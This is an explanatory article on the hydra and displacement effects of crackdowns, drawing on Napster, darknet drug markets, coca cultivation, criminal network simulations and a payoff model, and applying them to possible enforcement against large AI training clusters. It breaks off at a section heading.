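# Hydra and displacement effects: whether crackdowns push activity into decentralized forms, from Napster to AI training

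## What the hydra claim says

The hydra effect is the claim that striking a central target (a website, a company, the head of a gang) produces successors that are more numerous, more dispersed and harder to stop. The name comes from the serpent of Greek myth that grew two heads for every one cut off. The hydra effect is a pessimistic version of what criminologists call displacement, in which enforcement moves activity to another place, time, method, target or operator. People have made the claim about drug cartels, online drug markets and file sharing. It also bears on the newer question of what would happen if governments cracked down on the companies that train the largest artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

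The best-known early forecast was about file sharing. Napster, released in June 1999, was a free program that let people copy songs from one another's computers. The record industry sued that December. On 26 July 2000, a district court ordered the company to stop helping its users copy the labels' music, according to the Ninth Circuit's *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001). Napster kept running during the appeal and closed in 2001. The week after the order, an article in Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's online magazine, had already predicted that online sharing would probably grow "two heads for each one that is stricken down". Two alternatives, the file-sharing programs Gnutella and Freenet, already existed.

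### Centers and choke points

The forecast depended on how Napster was built. A system is centralized when it runs through servers, accounts or sites that one party controls. A town library is centralized because the council can stop all borrowing by locking the door. A system is decentralized when many independent parties run it and none of them can shut it all down. Neighbors who lend each other books have a decentralized library, because the lending continues if one of them moves away. A choke point is a part whose removal or control stops the rest from working.

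Napster was only partly decentralized. The songs sat on users' own machines and passed directly between them, as Prospect's *Why Napster matters* (2000) explained, while the company's computers held only a directory of who had which song. The labels could hardly sue 20 million users, so they went after the directory, without which nobody could find anything. Gnutella was slower, but it had no directory or other central computer to shut down. A user's computer sent a request to a few neighboring computers, which forwarded it to their own neighbors until it reached a machine that had the file.

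A network with no central computer can still have a center of another kind. Two days after the injunction, *Napster Users Flee* (Townley, 2000) reported that a website serving as a gateway to Gnutella had taken 1.2 million hits in 24 hours. The number is weak evidence of how many users moved, because it came from a company representative and counts hits, not people. The site also went down for several hours under the load, which is more telling because newcomers were using that single web page to reach the decentralized network.

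### Three claims in one

The hydra forecast contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that other services take up the activity after a shutdown. The second is that whatever survives is more decentralized than what came before. The third is that the people who carry on are harder to deter than the old operator was.

An invented example shows how these can occur separately. Suppose 100 traders sell fake designer handbags from a rented warehouse, and the police close it. In one town, 95 of the traders rent another warehouse a mile away. The trade has replaced itself almost completely, but its structure is the same as before, and the police can raid it again next month. In a second town, only 30 traders carry on, each from home, so the trade is decentralized but 70 percent smaller. In a third town, all 100 carry on from home, so the trade has replaced itself and decentralized,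 but it is easier to deter because each trader has a family and a day job to lose, and a few well-publicized fines scare most of them into quitting.

Real cases differ in the same ways. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019), an analysis of Bitcoin payments on 31 online drug markets and similar sites, found that abrupt closures reduced total trade only temporarily because users moved to existing markets. This replacement did not require decentralization. Dutch criminal networks look more like a case of lower visibility. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025), researchers working with the Dutch National Police found that networks adapted to crackdowns in ways that made them harder to see, while their activity held steady or, in some cases, rose. Lower visibility makes a network harder to threaten, but the network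 may still have a central leader.

### When the total goes up

The claim that two heads grow back for each one cut off can mean two things. In the weak sense of the hydra effect, successors appear after a crackdown. In the strong sense, total activity ends up higher than it would have been without the crackdown. The difference matters because two new services could each have a quarter of the old one's users, which would halve total activity even though there were more services.

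Most casual uses of the term establish only the weak sense. *The Kingpin Fallacy*, published by OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists who cover organized crime, applies it to the killing or capture of Mexican cartel bosses, on the ground that removing them fails to break the drug supply chain. The chain's survival is evidence of replacement, but it doesn't show whether more drugs flow afterward.

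Ecologists use the term in the strong sense. In *Infection-induced increases to population size during cycles in a discrete-time epidemic model*, Strube, Elgart and Childs (2024) trace the idea to a fisheries model that Ricker published in 1954. Under the historical definition they give, a population shows a hydra effect if it grows when mortality rises. If T is the population's long-run size and α is anything that harms its individual members, such as the death rate, the condition is ∂T/∂α > 0, meaning that more harm leads to a larger population. For populations that cycle regularly, they average the size over the whole cycle, so an increase in a single year is not enough to show the effect.

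Crowding explains how removing animals can leave more of them. In an invented example, fish breed once and die. If S fish survive the fishing season, they leave 7 × S × e^(−S/1000) young, where the exponential term reduces the number of young per parent as crowding increases. With no fishing, the stock settles at about 1,950 fish, counted at the start of each season. If boats take half the fish every year before they breed, it settles at about 2,500. At 80 percent it falls to roughly 1,700, and at 86 percent the fish die out. The ecologist Peter Abrams, who named the effect after the monster, warned in The Varsity's *His math models may help fix fisheries* (2005) that this kind of limit tends to arrive abruptly, without the population shrinking first. So even a true hydra effect at moderate pressure would not show that heavy pressure fails.

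Evidence from the wild is scarce, and the best of it comes from a small Californian lagoon. *Stage-specific overcompensation, the hydra effect, and the failure to eradicate an invasive predator* (Grosholz, Ashton and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to eradicate the European green crab there by trapping. The team cut the population from 125,000 in 2009 to under 10,000 in 2013, but a year later there were about 300,000. Their explanation was that adult green crabs eat young ones and the traps had caught mostly adults, so more young crabs survived. To test this, they put one adult and five juveniles in an outdoor tank, repeated the trial 81 times, and found that cannibalism became more likely as the size gap widened.

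Even this case is less clear-cut than it sounds, because trapping continued after 2014 and held the lagoon at 30,000 to 50,000 crabs from 2015 to 2018, far below the starting number. Under the averaging rule that Strube and colleagues apply, this is a dramatic spike within a long-run decline. Grosholz himself drew a moderate lesson, telling Kerlin in *When 'Eradicated' Species Bounce Back with a Vengeance* that it is better to keep the number of crabs low enough to protect the native species than to try to remove every last one.

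Applying the strong sense to websites requires a mechanism comparable to cannibalism. A dominant service might keep its rivals small because everyone is already there, and closing it would let them grow. For the strong sense to hold, the rivals would together have to attract more people than the old service would have kept. That could happen if, for instance, publicity around a court case brought in people who had never heard of file sharing, but it is a big assumption.

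### What would have happened anyway

Grosholz and colleagues also monitored four nearby bays where nobody removed crabs, and saw no comparable explosion in crab numbers there. This let them largely rule out a warm year or some other regional cause. Earlier reports of fish multiplying after a cull had no such comparison, so the team gave them less weight. Napster has no such comparison either, because nobody can observe how the internet of 2000 would have developed if Napster had won its case.

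The hydra claim faces a counterfactual problem, because a successor that appears after a shutdown might have appeared anyway. The effect of a shutdown is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, which nobody observes. Suppose file sharing doubles in the two years after a service closes. Faster home connections and cheaper disks might have caused the same doubling without the shutdown. Or sharing might have tripled if the service had stayed open, in which case the shutdown worked rather well even though sharing still grew.

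The dates in the Napster case don't show whether the crackdown led to decentralized successors. Gnutella's first version went online early in 2000, months before the injunction, so the injunction cannot have caused its creation. The lawsuit might have, since programmers could anticipate an injunction and had reason to build something without a central directory. If so, counting only successors that appeared after the injunction would miss part of the hydra effect. But counting every successor that appeared after the lawsuit would include projects with other motives, such as Freenet. Its designer, Ian Clarke, wanted a way to store information that no one could censor, an idea that would have been attractive even without a lawsuit over music.

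People often confuse the hydra claim with the claim that a technology is unstoppable. Both predict similar headlines, but they have different implications for whether to attempt a shutdown. Hilden (2001), in *The Ninth Circuit's Napster Decision*, asked whether a court should issue a ruling that it cannot broadly enforce because the technology will spread regardless. If the spread is inevitable, a shutdown is wasted effort or at best buys some time, whereas if the hydra effect is real, it makes matters worse.

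### Someone to threaten

Deterrence works by threatening a penalty that outweighs the gain. Someone who would gain G from an activity, but faces a probability p of a penalty C, has reason to stop once p × C is larger than G. People are bad at estimating p, so in practice deterrence depends on the risk they think they run. Unplugging a server, by contrast, works whatever its owner thinks about the risk. Deterrence needs a person or organization that can receive the threat, has something to lose and can stop.

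Napster was a company, so it could be sued, but many people in 2000 thought Gnutella offered no such target. MC Press Online's *Napster the ethics of convenience* said the industry would "find no one to threaten, no one to sue". Townley was more careful, saying that the labels could still go after individual users but that this would be prohibitively expensive.

A hypothetical example shows why that seemed right. If a user saves $100 a year on music and a lawsuit would cost them $5,000, the threat outweighs the gain only when the yearly chance of being sued is above 2 percent. Deterring 20 million such users would take more than 400,000 lawsuits a year.

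But users do not all matter equally. Prospect cited a study by Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center in which 70 percent of Gnutella's users offered no files, while the most generous 1 percent supplied 40 percent of the total. One percent of 20 million is 200,000 people, and giving each of them a 2 percent annual risk of being sued would take about 4,000 lawsuits a year. That is still a lot of lawsuits, but it is a hundredth of the number needed to create the same risk for all 20 million users. A network designed without a center can therefore still depend on a fairly small group of identifiable people.

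### Why AI training has had a center

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for any input. Training sets these parameters. A computer gives the model an example, such as a sentence with the next word hidden, compares the model's prediction with the real word, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. Engineers measure the processing power, or compute, that a training run uses in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic.

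Frontier training, meaning the runs behind the most capable models, takes an enormous number of those steps. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take a single chip performing 10^15 operations a second about 3,000 years. It would take 50,000 such chips a little over three weeks, if they ran at full speed throughout. But the chips can't work independently. Under the standard method, each group of chips processes some examples, and then all of them have to combine their nudges before the next step begins, because that step starts from the updated parameters. For a large model, that can mean moving hundreds of gigabytes many thousands of times. Special cabling inside a cluster completes each exchange in seconds or less, while a home internet connection could take hours. So developers have packed their chips together in large clusters.

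Not every big computation is like this. Prospect described SETI@home, which used two million home computers to search radio-telescope recordings for signs of alien life, and which had about ten times the power of any conventional supercomputer of 2000. Each machine could examine its own chunk of the recording without consulting the others, so slow connections did little harm. (The chunks all came from one central clearing-house, so the project had a choke point anyway.)

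Applied to AI, the hydra claim is that pressure on the owners of large clusters will push development into decentralized training, in which many independent parties would contribute hardware over the internet to train one model. A large cluster is about as easy to threaten as Napster was, because it has an owner, an address and an electricity supply. Multi-site training links several data centers to train a single model, but one owner still controls them all.

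If decentralized training grows after a crackdown on AI companies, some of that growth, too, would probably have happened without the crackdown. In 2000 at least three start-ups, Parabon, Popular Power and Distributed Science, were already recruiting home computers in the hope of renting out their combined power, though no court had forced them to. Idle hardware is cheap, which is reason enough to try to pool it.

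## How to tell whether enforcement moves activity or reduces it

Criminologists have debated displacement since the 1970s, mostly in street crime, and have developed terms and some arithmetic that also help assess hydra claims. *Crime Prevention and the Displacement Phenomenon* (Reppetto, 1976) described five kinds of displacement, and in 1990 Barr and Pease added a sixth, in which a new offender replaces the original one. The table gives an online example of each.

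| What changes | Online example |
|---|---|
| Place | A drug seller whose marketplace closes opens a shop on another one |
| Time | An illegal sports streamer broadcasts only when the staff who handle complaints are off work |
| Method | A seller stops posting public listings and takes orders by encrypted chat |
| Target | A phishing gang, blocked by one bank's new login check, turns to another bank's customers |
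| Offense | A seller of stolen card numbers switches to forged passports |
| Offender | Police arrest a dealer, and rivals take over his customers |

Decentralization is mostly a change of method, though it can come with other changes. For example, a Napster user who moved to Gnutella changed both place and method.

Offender displacement is unusually well documented in one online case. In December 2014, Dutch police arrested a man who sold MDMA (ecstasy) as HollandOnline on Agora, a darknet market. Darknet markets sell mostly drugs, and people reach them through anonymizing software and pay in cryptocurrency. Ladegaard (2019), in *Crime displacement in digital drug markets*, used customer reviews to estimate Dutch MDMA sellers' weekly revenue before and after the arrest. HollandOnline had earned about $11,800 a week. The 18 established rivals studied gained about $7,000 a week in total, replacing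 roughly 59 percent of his sales, and the combined revenue of all 19 sellers fell by 11 percent. The police kept the arrest quiet until March 2015, so fear of arrest probably contributed little to the fall.

The fall in total sales is less certain than the replacement. Ladegaard calls the fall significant, but his statistical model, which allowed for Christmas and site outages, estimated a drop of about 2 percent in all Dutch MDMA sales, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. This estimate is too imprecise to distinguish a fall from a rise.

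### The weighted displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003) proposed the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity* to measure displacement between places. The WDQ compares the change in crime around a target area with the change inside it. It uses crime counts from the target area, from a buffer zone around it where displaced crime would probably appear, and from a comparison area unaffected by enforcement, to estimate how crime would have changed anyway.

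The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police analysts, writes the formula this way:

WDQ = (Da/Ca − Db/Cb) ÷ (Ra/Ca − Rb/Cb)

R is the number of crimes in the target area, D the number in the buffer and C the number in the comparison area. The letter b means before the intervention and a means after it.

Suppose police send extra patrols to a few blocks with a lot of burglaries. Burglaries there fall from 200 to 150 a year, while in the surrounding streets they rise from 100 to 150. In a similar district across the city with no extra patrols, burglaries rise from 400 to 500, or 25 percent. Without the patrols, the target blocks would probably have had 250 burglaries and the surrounding streets 125. The patrols therefore prevented 100 burglaries in the target blocks, while 25 extra ones happened nearby. Without the comparison district, it would look as if 50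 burglaries had simply moved next door.

The formula gives the same answer. The numerator is 150/500 − 100/400 = 0.05 and the denominator is 150/500 − 200/400 = −0.20, so the quotient is −0.25. A quarter of the prevented burglaries moved to the buffer, and the city still had 75 fewer burglaries than it would otherwise have had.

If crime fell in the target area relative to the comparison area, a positive quotient indicates a diffusion of benefits, meaning enforcement also reduced crime it did not target. A quotient between 0 and −1 means displacement offset part of the gain. A quotient below −1 means the extra crime in the buffer outweighed the gain, as the strong sense of the hydra effect predicts. If crime did not fall in the target area, a rise nearby does not count as displacement under Bowers and Johnson's method, because there was no prevented crime to move.

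Real projects can come out positive. In one example from Center for Problem-Oriented Policing materials, crime fell from 207 to 110 incidents in the target area and from 178 to 157 in the buffer, while the comparison area went from 308 to 318. This gives a quotient of about 0.26, so for every four crimes the project prevented in the target area, about one more disappeared nearby. (The guide prints 0.411, which its own numbers do not produce.)

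The quotient is unreliable when crime in the target area barely changes, because the bottom of the fraction is close to zero and a few incidents can change the result dramatically. A later test by Wheeler and Ratcliffe, which ArcGIS's *Weighted Displacement Difference Tool Reference* describes, compares differences in counts instead and adds a second buffer around the comparison area. Neither calculation accounts for how serious the crimes are. If 100 burglaries are replaced by 100 picked pockets, the count stays the same, but most people would call that an improvement. Criminologists call this benign displacement, and a shift toward something worse malign displacement.

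### What studies of street crime found

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational prevention, which makes a particular offense harder or riskier through measures such as better locks, lighting or identity checks. The evaluations included about 570 tests for side effects. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the tests, and diffusion of benefits, meaning that crime also fell beyond the measure's target, appeared in 27 percent. In the 13 studies with enough data to compare the two, spatial displacement was on average smaller than the original gain.

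These percentages are shares of checks, so they do not mean that 26 percent of crime moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* lists 272 checks for crime moving to another place, and 23 percent of those found it. It lists only 31 checks for a change in timing, and 36 percent of those found one. The table has no category for new offenders taking over, which is the kind of displacement the HollandOnline case involved. The review is therefore good evidence that crime does not always move, but much weaker evidence about illegal markets where someone else can replace a missing seller.

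Most evaluations treated displacement as an afterthought. *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2006) describes a controlled study in Jersey City, New Jersey, designed to look for it. Police cracked down on two sites, one known for street prostitution and the other for drug dealing, but not on the neighboring catchment areas. Researchers interviewed offenders and made more than 6,000 twenty-minute observations of the streets, so they did not have to rely on the police's own crime records. Prostitution and drug activity did not simply move to the neighboring areas, which improved as well.

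Two sites are a small sample, but later reviews found similar results. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) covers 65 studies of policing concentrated on small high-crime places, 27 of them randomized experiments. Of the 78 tests in those studies, 62 found noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. Where researchers also measured the surrounding areas, crime on average fell there too, an effect called diffusion of benefits, although an experiment by Blattman and colleagues in Bogotá found modest displacement. *The effects of hot spots policing on violence* (Turchan and Braga, 2024) found that violence fell at the targeted places, with no evidence that it moved elsewhere. That paper reused data from an earlier review, so it is more a closer look at violence than an independent confirmation.

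Offenders often find that moving is more trouble than it's worth. They prefer places and methods they know, so displacement becomes less likely with distance from their usual locations, which criminologists call familiarity decay. Some offenders in Jersey City told interviewers they avoided other areas because they considered those areas someone else's territory. After a crackdown in London, women selling sex on the street said the obvious alternative was too far away, and many gave up the trade. Offenders may also overestimate how far a crackdown extends and avoid nearby streets that the police are not watching, which would produce diffusion.

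Even when another market turns up nearby, the old one may not have moved there. After police closed a marijuana market in Newport News, Virginia, people claimed that it had relocated. But the supposed replacement was much smaller and sold heroin, and observers saw none of the former marijuana dealers there.

The street studies have a serious limitation, however. Mazeika pointed out in a University of Maryland dissertation that virtually all the policing studies looked for displacement only in small zones right next to the target. If offenders moved across the city or switched to internet fraud, the studies would have counted that as a reduction in crime.

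### The balloon effect

Studies of the cocaine trade look for displacement across national borders. The balloon effect is the claim that suppressing drug production in one region makes it expand in another, as air moves when someone squeezes a balloon. The standard example is the growing of coca, the plant used to make cocaine, in the 1990s. Peru began shooting down planes that carried semi-processed coca to Colombia, and Bolivia later pulled up much of its crop. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates that the two countries' combined coca area fell by about 106,000 hectares between 1995 and 2000, while Colombia's grew by about 112,000. The total for the three countries rose slightly, from about 215,000 hectares to 221,000.

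That is nearly perfect replacement, but there is no comparison area, and Colombian cultivation might have grown anyway as armed groups took control of more of the countryside. Colombia later sprayed large areas of coca with herbicide from the air, and its crop fell by about 77,000 hectares between 2000 and 2003. Peru and Bolivia together added only about 10,000 hectares, far less than would be expected if the balloon effect were automatic.

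Mejía, Restrepo and Rozo (2017), in *On the Effects of Enforcement on Illegal Markets*, found a better way to isolate the effect of spraying. After Ecuador complained about drifting herbicide, Colombia promised in 2006 not to spray within 10 kilometers of the border. The 10-kilometer line was unrelated to how well coca grew, so land just inside it was a reasonable comparison for land just outside. They estimated that spraying one more hectare reduced coca cultivation by only 0.022 to 0.03 hectares, which means the government had to spray about 33 to 45 hectares to eliminate one hectare of coca.

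Comparing coca cultivation in the sprayed area and the protected strip beside it cannot measure displacement across the whole country, but it limits how much local displacement could explain the poor result. If farmers had moved their coca into the strip, cultivation would have fallen on one side of the line and risen on the other, and the gap would have exaggerated the effect of spraying. The gap was tiny, so it seems that most growers near the line didn't need to move, perhaps because they could replant or save their crops. Enforcement can therefore fail without displacing activity, because it does little to the target.

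Coca has since spread well beyond its earlier peak. UNODC estimated that Colombia alone had 253,000 hectares in 2023, more than all three countries had in 2000. Its estimate of Colombia's potential cocaine output rose by 53 percent that year, though the planted area grew by only 10 percent. UNODC's *World Drug Report 2025* put world production in 2023 at 3,708 tons, about a third more than in 2022. Counting websites after a shutdown can mislead in the same way as counting hectares, because the amount of business the sites do can change much more than their number.

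### Why online activity may behave differently

As in the cocaine trade, displaced online business can turn up far away, but moving it is much easier than planting a new field. A dealer who loses a street corner has to find another, learn who controls it and hope that customers follow, whereas a darknet seller can register at a new market that looks much like the old one. Ladegaard points out that directories list the available markets and that buyers can compare sellers before they commit. Sellers can also take their reputations with them, because many markets adopted systems for verifying a seller's identity from elsewhere, according to Ouellet, Maimon and colleagues in *The Network of Online Stolen Data Markets*.

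Moving to a new market is risky because it may be a scam or a police trap. It also takes effort, and a casual user may not bother, just as a casual shoplifter is unlikely to cross town when the local store improves its security. The people with the most to gain from continuing are probably the most likely to move.

Displacement is hard to measure online because a website has no surrounding streets where an analyst could look for it. Past movements between sites can substitute for physical distance. Ouellet and colleagues tracked 979 seller names across 17 markets for stolen data over about 12 weeks in 2020 and 2021, a period that included the seizure of DarkMarket, a large site. Nearly all the markets were connected, directly or through others, by sellers who used more than one. Earlier movements between markets predicted later ones both before and after the seizure. An analyst could therefore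 look for displacement in the markets that already shared sellers with a targeted site.

Finding a comparison group is harder, because displaced users can reach almost any other site. If the 25 displaced burglaries in the earlier example had happened in the comparison district instead of the surrounding streets, the comparison count would be 525, the buffer count would be 125, and the quotient would be about +0.06. The displacement would then look like a slight diffusion of benefits, and the patrols would look more effective than they were. Studies of piracy shutdowns reduce this problem by comparing groups of people who had relied on the closed site to different degrees.

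Unlike police statistics, online records let researchers follow individual sellers from site to site, but only by the names sellers use in public. If someone closes a shop on a darknet market and keeps selling to the same customers through private messages, the records look the same as if that person had quit.

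## What an operator gains and pays by decentralizing

An operator who decentralizes gets a service that no single raid can end, but makes decisions more slowly, has less control over quality and has more trouble finding people to trust. Whether a crackdown pushes activity into decentralized forms depends largely on how that benefit compares with the drawbacks.

### What happens when a network loses its hub

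Network researchers describe a system as nodes, such as people or computers, and the links between them. Suppose ten people swap bootleg concert recordings. In a star network, one of them is the hub and deals with each of the other nine, who don't know one another. If the police arrest the hub, the others have nobody to swap with. In a mesh, the ten might form a circle in which each person deals with the two nearest people on each side. If the police arrest any one of them, four people each lose a contact, but the remaining nine can still reach one another, directly or through others in the circle.

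Most networks fall between these extremes, and a formula known as the Molloy-Reed condition gives a rough idea of when they hold together. Let k be a node's degree, meaning the number of links it has. A large network with randomly placed links has a large connected component (a group that contains a sizable share of the nodes, all able to reach one another) if

⟨k²⟩ ÷ ⟨k⟩ > 2

where the angle brackets mean an average over all nodes.

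Cohen, Erez and colleagues derived the condition in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, roughly as follows. If a rumor travels along a random link, it is more likely to reach someone with many links, because there are more ways to reach that person. The person it reaches has ⟨k²⟩ ÷ ⟨k⟩ links on average, where k is the number of links each person has. One of those links brought the rumor, and the person needs on average at least one more to pass it on, so ⟨k²⟩ ÷ ⟨k⟩ must be at least 2.

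In a network of 1,000 traders with 2,000 links among them, the average trader has four links. Let κ be the average squared number of links per trader divided by the average number. If every trader has exactly four links, κ is 16 ÷ 4 = 4. If 100 hubs have 31 links each and the other 900 traders have one each, the average is still four, but the average square is 97 and κ is about 24. According to Cohen and colleagues, a network breaks up once a share 1 − 1/(κ − 1) of its nodes has failed at random. That share is about 67 percent for the even network and 96 percent for the one with hubs.

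The network with hubs is vulnerable to targeted arrests, although it otherwise looks sturdier than the even network, which has no such obvious targets. Arresting the 100 hubs, a tenth of the total, leaves 900 traders with at most one contact each, so the largest surviving group is a pair.

Albert, Jeong and Barabási made the same comparison in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), using simulated networks of 10,000 nodes. When all nodes had roughly the same number of links, it made little difference whether they removed nodes at random or started with the best connected. In networks with hubs, removing a random 5 percent of nodes did not change the average shortest path between two nodes, but removing the best-connected 5 percent doubled it. They found the same weakness in a map of 6,209 internet nodes, which broke apart after they removed about 3 percent of the nodes,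 starting with the best connected. By contrast, Cohen and colleagues calculated that random breakdowns would have to destroy over 99 percent of the internet's nodes to break it up.

The internet had no central owner, but it was still vulnerable to a targeted attack because so many of its connections ran through a few busy nodes.

But police can target the hubs only if they can identify them. Da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues studied a child sexual abuse forum on the dark web that Brazil's Federal Police raided between 2014 and 2016, in *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation* (2020). Only 7.4 percent of the forum's users shared relevant material. The police would have had to target about 60 percent of that core group to break the network's connections completely, and their arrests did about as much damage as removing users at random would have.

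Deterring deals may be a better aim than breaking the connections between users, because a market can lose its customers' confidence while most of those connections remain intact. Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, simulated attacks on a darknet market using records of 16,847 drug deals among 7,295 users. Removing the most important users worked well on a large scale. But when the simulated police could reach only a small part of the network, they deterred more deals by removing many weakly connected users or by flooding the network with noise.

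### What spreading out costs

A central operator can change a price or fix a security hole with one decision. In a decentralized system, many independent people have to hear about the change and agree to it, and some of them won't bother.

Quality control gets harder for a similar reason. The owner of a marketplace can inspect goods, refund a cheated buyer and expel the seller. If nobody runs the market, buyers have to check sellers themselves or rely on ratings that a dishonest seller can fake. These problems also help explain why decentralized activity often returns to large intermediaries.

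Trust is especially a problem for illegal businesses, since a drug dealer can't sue a supplier who keeps the money. In Baccara and Bar-Isaac's economic model (*How to organize crime*, 2008), spreading information widely within a criminal organization can make it more efficient, partly by strengthening trust, but also leaves it more vulnerable to the police. The better structure in the model can be either a hierarchy or a set of cells, which are small groups that know little about one another.

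A boss can gain some protection while keeping control of a centralized organization. In the simulations in *Growth and Containment of a Hierarchical Criminal Network* (2015), the most robust organizations already had enough layers of members to shield the kingpin from arrest when the police intervened.

A group whose members work closely together can do more business, but each contact is another chance for the police to notice them. Criminologists call this the efficiency-security trade-off. *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact* (Manzi and Calderoni, 2026) credits Morselli, Giguère and Petit (2007) with formalizing it. The balance depends partly on time-to-task, or how soon the group has to act. Members of a drug ring that delivers every week have to talk constantly, whereas people plotting a single attack can go for months with little contact. Later evidence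 doesn't consistently support such a neat division between criminals and terrorists.

Manzi and Calderoni simulated cocaine gangs over five years to see whether efficiency or security helps a group survive, using court records from an investigation of a Naples clan. The "efficient" gangs made large deals and recruited quickly, while the "secure" gangs handled smaller quantities and recruited only people they trusted. The secure gangs gave up some of the same scale and flexibility that decentralized groups do, though they were not necessarily decentralized themselves.

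Without major raids, secrecy made gangs less likely to survive. About 85 percent of the efficient gangs lasted the five years, compared with fewer than half of the secure ones. The table shows how many survived when every gang suffered one raid of the same size.

| Share of members arrested | Efficient gangs surviving | Secure gangs surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49.1% | 16.5% |
| 20% | 36.0% | 15.2% |
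| 40% | 19.2% | 14.9% |

About 97 percent of collapses happened because a gang could no longer cover its costs, though arrests had often caused the shortfall. At the most cautious settings, more than 95 percent of gangs collapsed whatever the police did.

The secure gangs did better than the efficient ones only in a second set of simulations, and only when arrests were heavy. In those runs, the efficient gangs could expect an average of about 2.5 major raids and the secure ones about one. Manzi and Calderoni had no firm data on how often police raid each kind of gang, so they chose numbers that fit the theory. Their results are better evidence that secrecy has large drawbacks than that its benefits outweigh them at any particular level of enforcement.

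There is some evidence, from one drug network, that real offenders trade efficiency for security. Berlusconi (2021) used wiretapped conversations to study the network before and after the police targeted it. Afterward, its members put security ahead of efficiency, and they kept working together even after the police arrested the key player.

### Whether pressure makes networks spread out

Not every network becomes more cautious under pressure. Public Safety Canada's *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016) describes a simulation by Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014) of a crackdown on cannabis growers in the Netherlands. They reconstructed the network from police intelligence and arrest records from 2008 to 2012, and identified the roles the business needed, such as coordinators, owners of shops that sell growing equipment, and specialists who tamper with the electricity supply. Then they simulated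 five ways of removing people. Two targeted well-connected members, two targeted members with valuable skills, and one picked members at random.

None of the five disrupted the network effectively, and in some cases it became more efficient. Public Safety Canada explains that the growers had probably been working inefficiently and had no reason to change until the arrests forced them to reorganize. But a network that reorganized this way also became more visible over time, which would give the police new chances to find the replacements. The growers had become more efficient but less secure, the opposite of what the hydra claim predicts. A simulated street gang in *Structural resilience and recovery of a criminal network after disruption* also became more compact as it recovered.

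van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2025), in *The Paradox of Intervention*, reached a different result with another model of Dutch criminal networks. Some of their simulated crackdowns left a network with fewer links, which made it harder to see, but with more criminal activity. Many of the other networks simply returned to their earlier state. This work lies behind the University of Amsterdam's warning that crackdowns can make criminal networks less visible. The team fitted the model to police intelligence from 2006 to 2023, but the crackdowns in this version of the study were simulated, so it is weaker evidence than a record of what networks did after real arrests.

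The two Dutch models probably disagree because they make different assumptions about how people respond to an arrest. In the cannabis simulation, as *The Paradox of Intervention* describes it, anyone who lost a partner looked for a replacement through their social network. This tended to connect distant people and shorten the paths between them. In van Elteren and colleagues' model, members could also weigh the benefits of each contact against the risk, and could drop contacts or give up crime. A network is more likely to spread out if its members fear detection more than they need new partners.

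### A simple model of the choice

The following model uses invented numbers for illustration. An operator earns V from a service, pays C to run it, and has a probability p of losing L to fines, seizures or prison. The expected payoff is V − C − pL. Suppose V and L are both 100, and an operator who quits gets zero.

The central form costs 20 to run, and a crackdown raises its chance of the loss from 10 percent to 90 percent. The decentralized form costs 60, and a crackdown raises its chance of the loss from 5 percent to 10 percent. The last row shows an operator for whom decentralizing costs 95.

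| Form | Payoff before the crackdown | Payoff after the crackdown |
|---|---|---|
| Central, C = 20 | 100 − 20 − 10 = 70 | 100 − 20 − 90 = −10 |
| Decentralized, C = 60 | 100 − 60 − 5 = 35 | 100 − 60 − 10 = 30 |
| Decentralized, C = 95 | 100 − 95 − 5 = 0 | 100 − 95 − 10 = −5 |

A crackdown can lead an operator to decentralize or deter it altogether, depending on the cost of the decentralized form. Before the crackdown, the operator stays centralized because decentralizing would halve the payoff. Afterward, the centralized form loses money, so the operator decentralizes if the decentralized form costs 60 and quits if it costs 95.

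Decentralizing beats staying central when its extra running cost is smaller than the expected loss it avoids. Here the extra cost is 40, and decentralizing avoids an expected loss of 5 before the crackdown and 80 afterward. It must also beat quitting, so after the crackdown it must cost less than 90.

An operator may decentralize well before the central form becomes unprofitable. If the decentralized form costs 60 and its chance of loss stays at 10 percent, it becomes the better choice once the central form's chance of loss passes 50 percent. But the central form still makes money until that chance reaches 80 percent, so an operator who could not decentralize would stay central up to that point and then quit.

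Operators also differ in how much it costs them to decentralize. Suppose 100 operators have costs spread evenly between 50 and 100. None decentralizes before the crackdown. Afterward, the 80 who can do it for less than 90 decentralize, and the other 20 quit. Total activity falls by a fifth, and all that remains is decentralized. The survivors are also harder to deter. For example, an operator with a cost of 60 will quit only if the authorities raise the chance of loss in the decentralized form from 10 percent to more than 40 percent.

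In this model, a crackdown can only lower payoffs, so it never increases the number of operators. It can lead to more dispersed successors, but it can't produce the strong form of the hydra effect, in which total activity grows.

The model leaves out several things that could change the result, including the operator's option to move abroad and stay centralized. If running the central form from a more tolerant country costs 40 and carries a 10 percent chance of loss, it yields 50, which is more than decentralizing would. Tougher enforcement at home would then lead the operator to move the service abroad rather than decentralize it.

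An operator who believes in uncensorable communication, as Freenet's designer did, may keep going at a financial loss. If the satisfaction is worth 10 to them, a financial payoff of −5 becomes a total payoff of 5, and they continue through a crackdown that would drive out a commercial operator.

Finally, the model treats the cost of decentralizing as fixed, but it can fall once one programmer has written software that works without a central server, because others can copy it. If it falls from 95 to 60, a crackdown that at first made operators quit could produce decentralized successors a few years later. A study that followed the market for only a few months would record the crackdown as a success.

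## How lawsuits changed the design of file sharing

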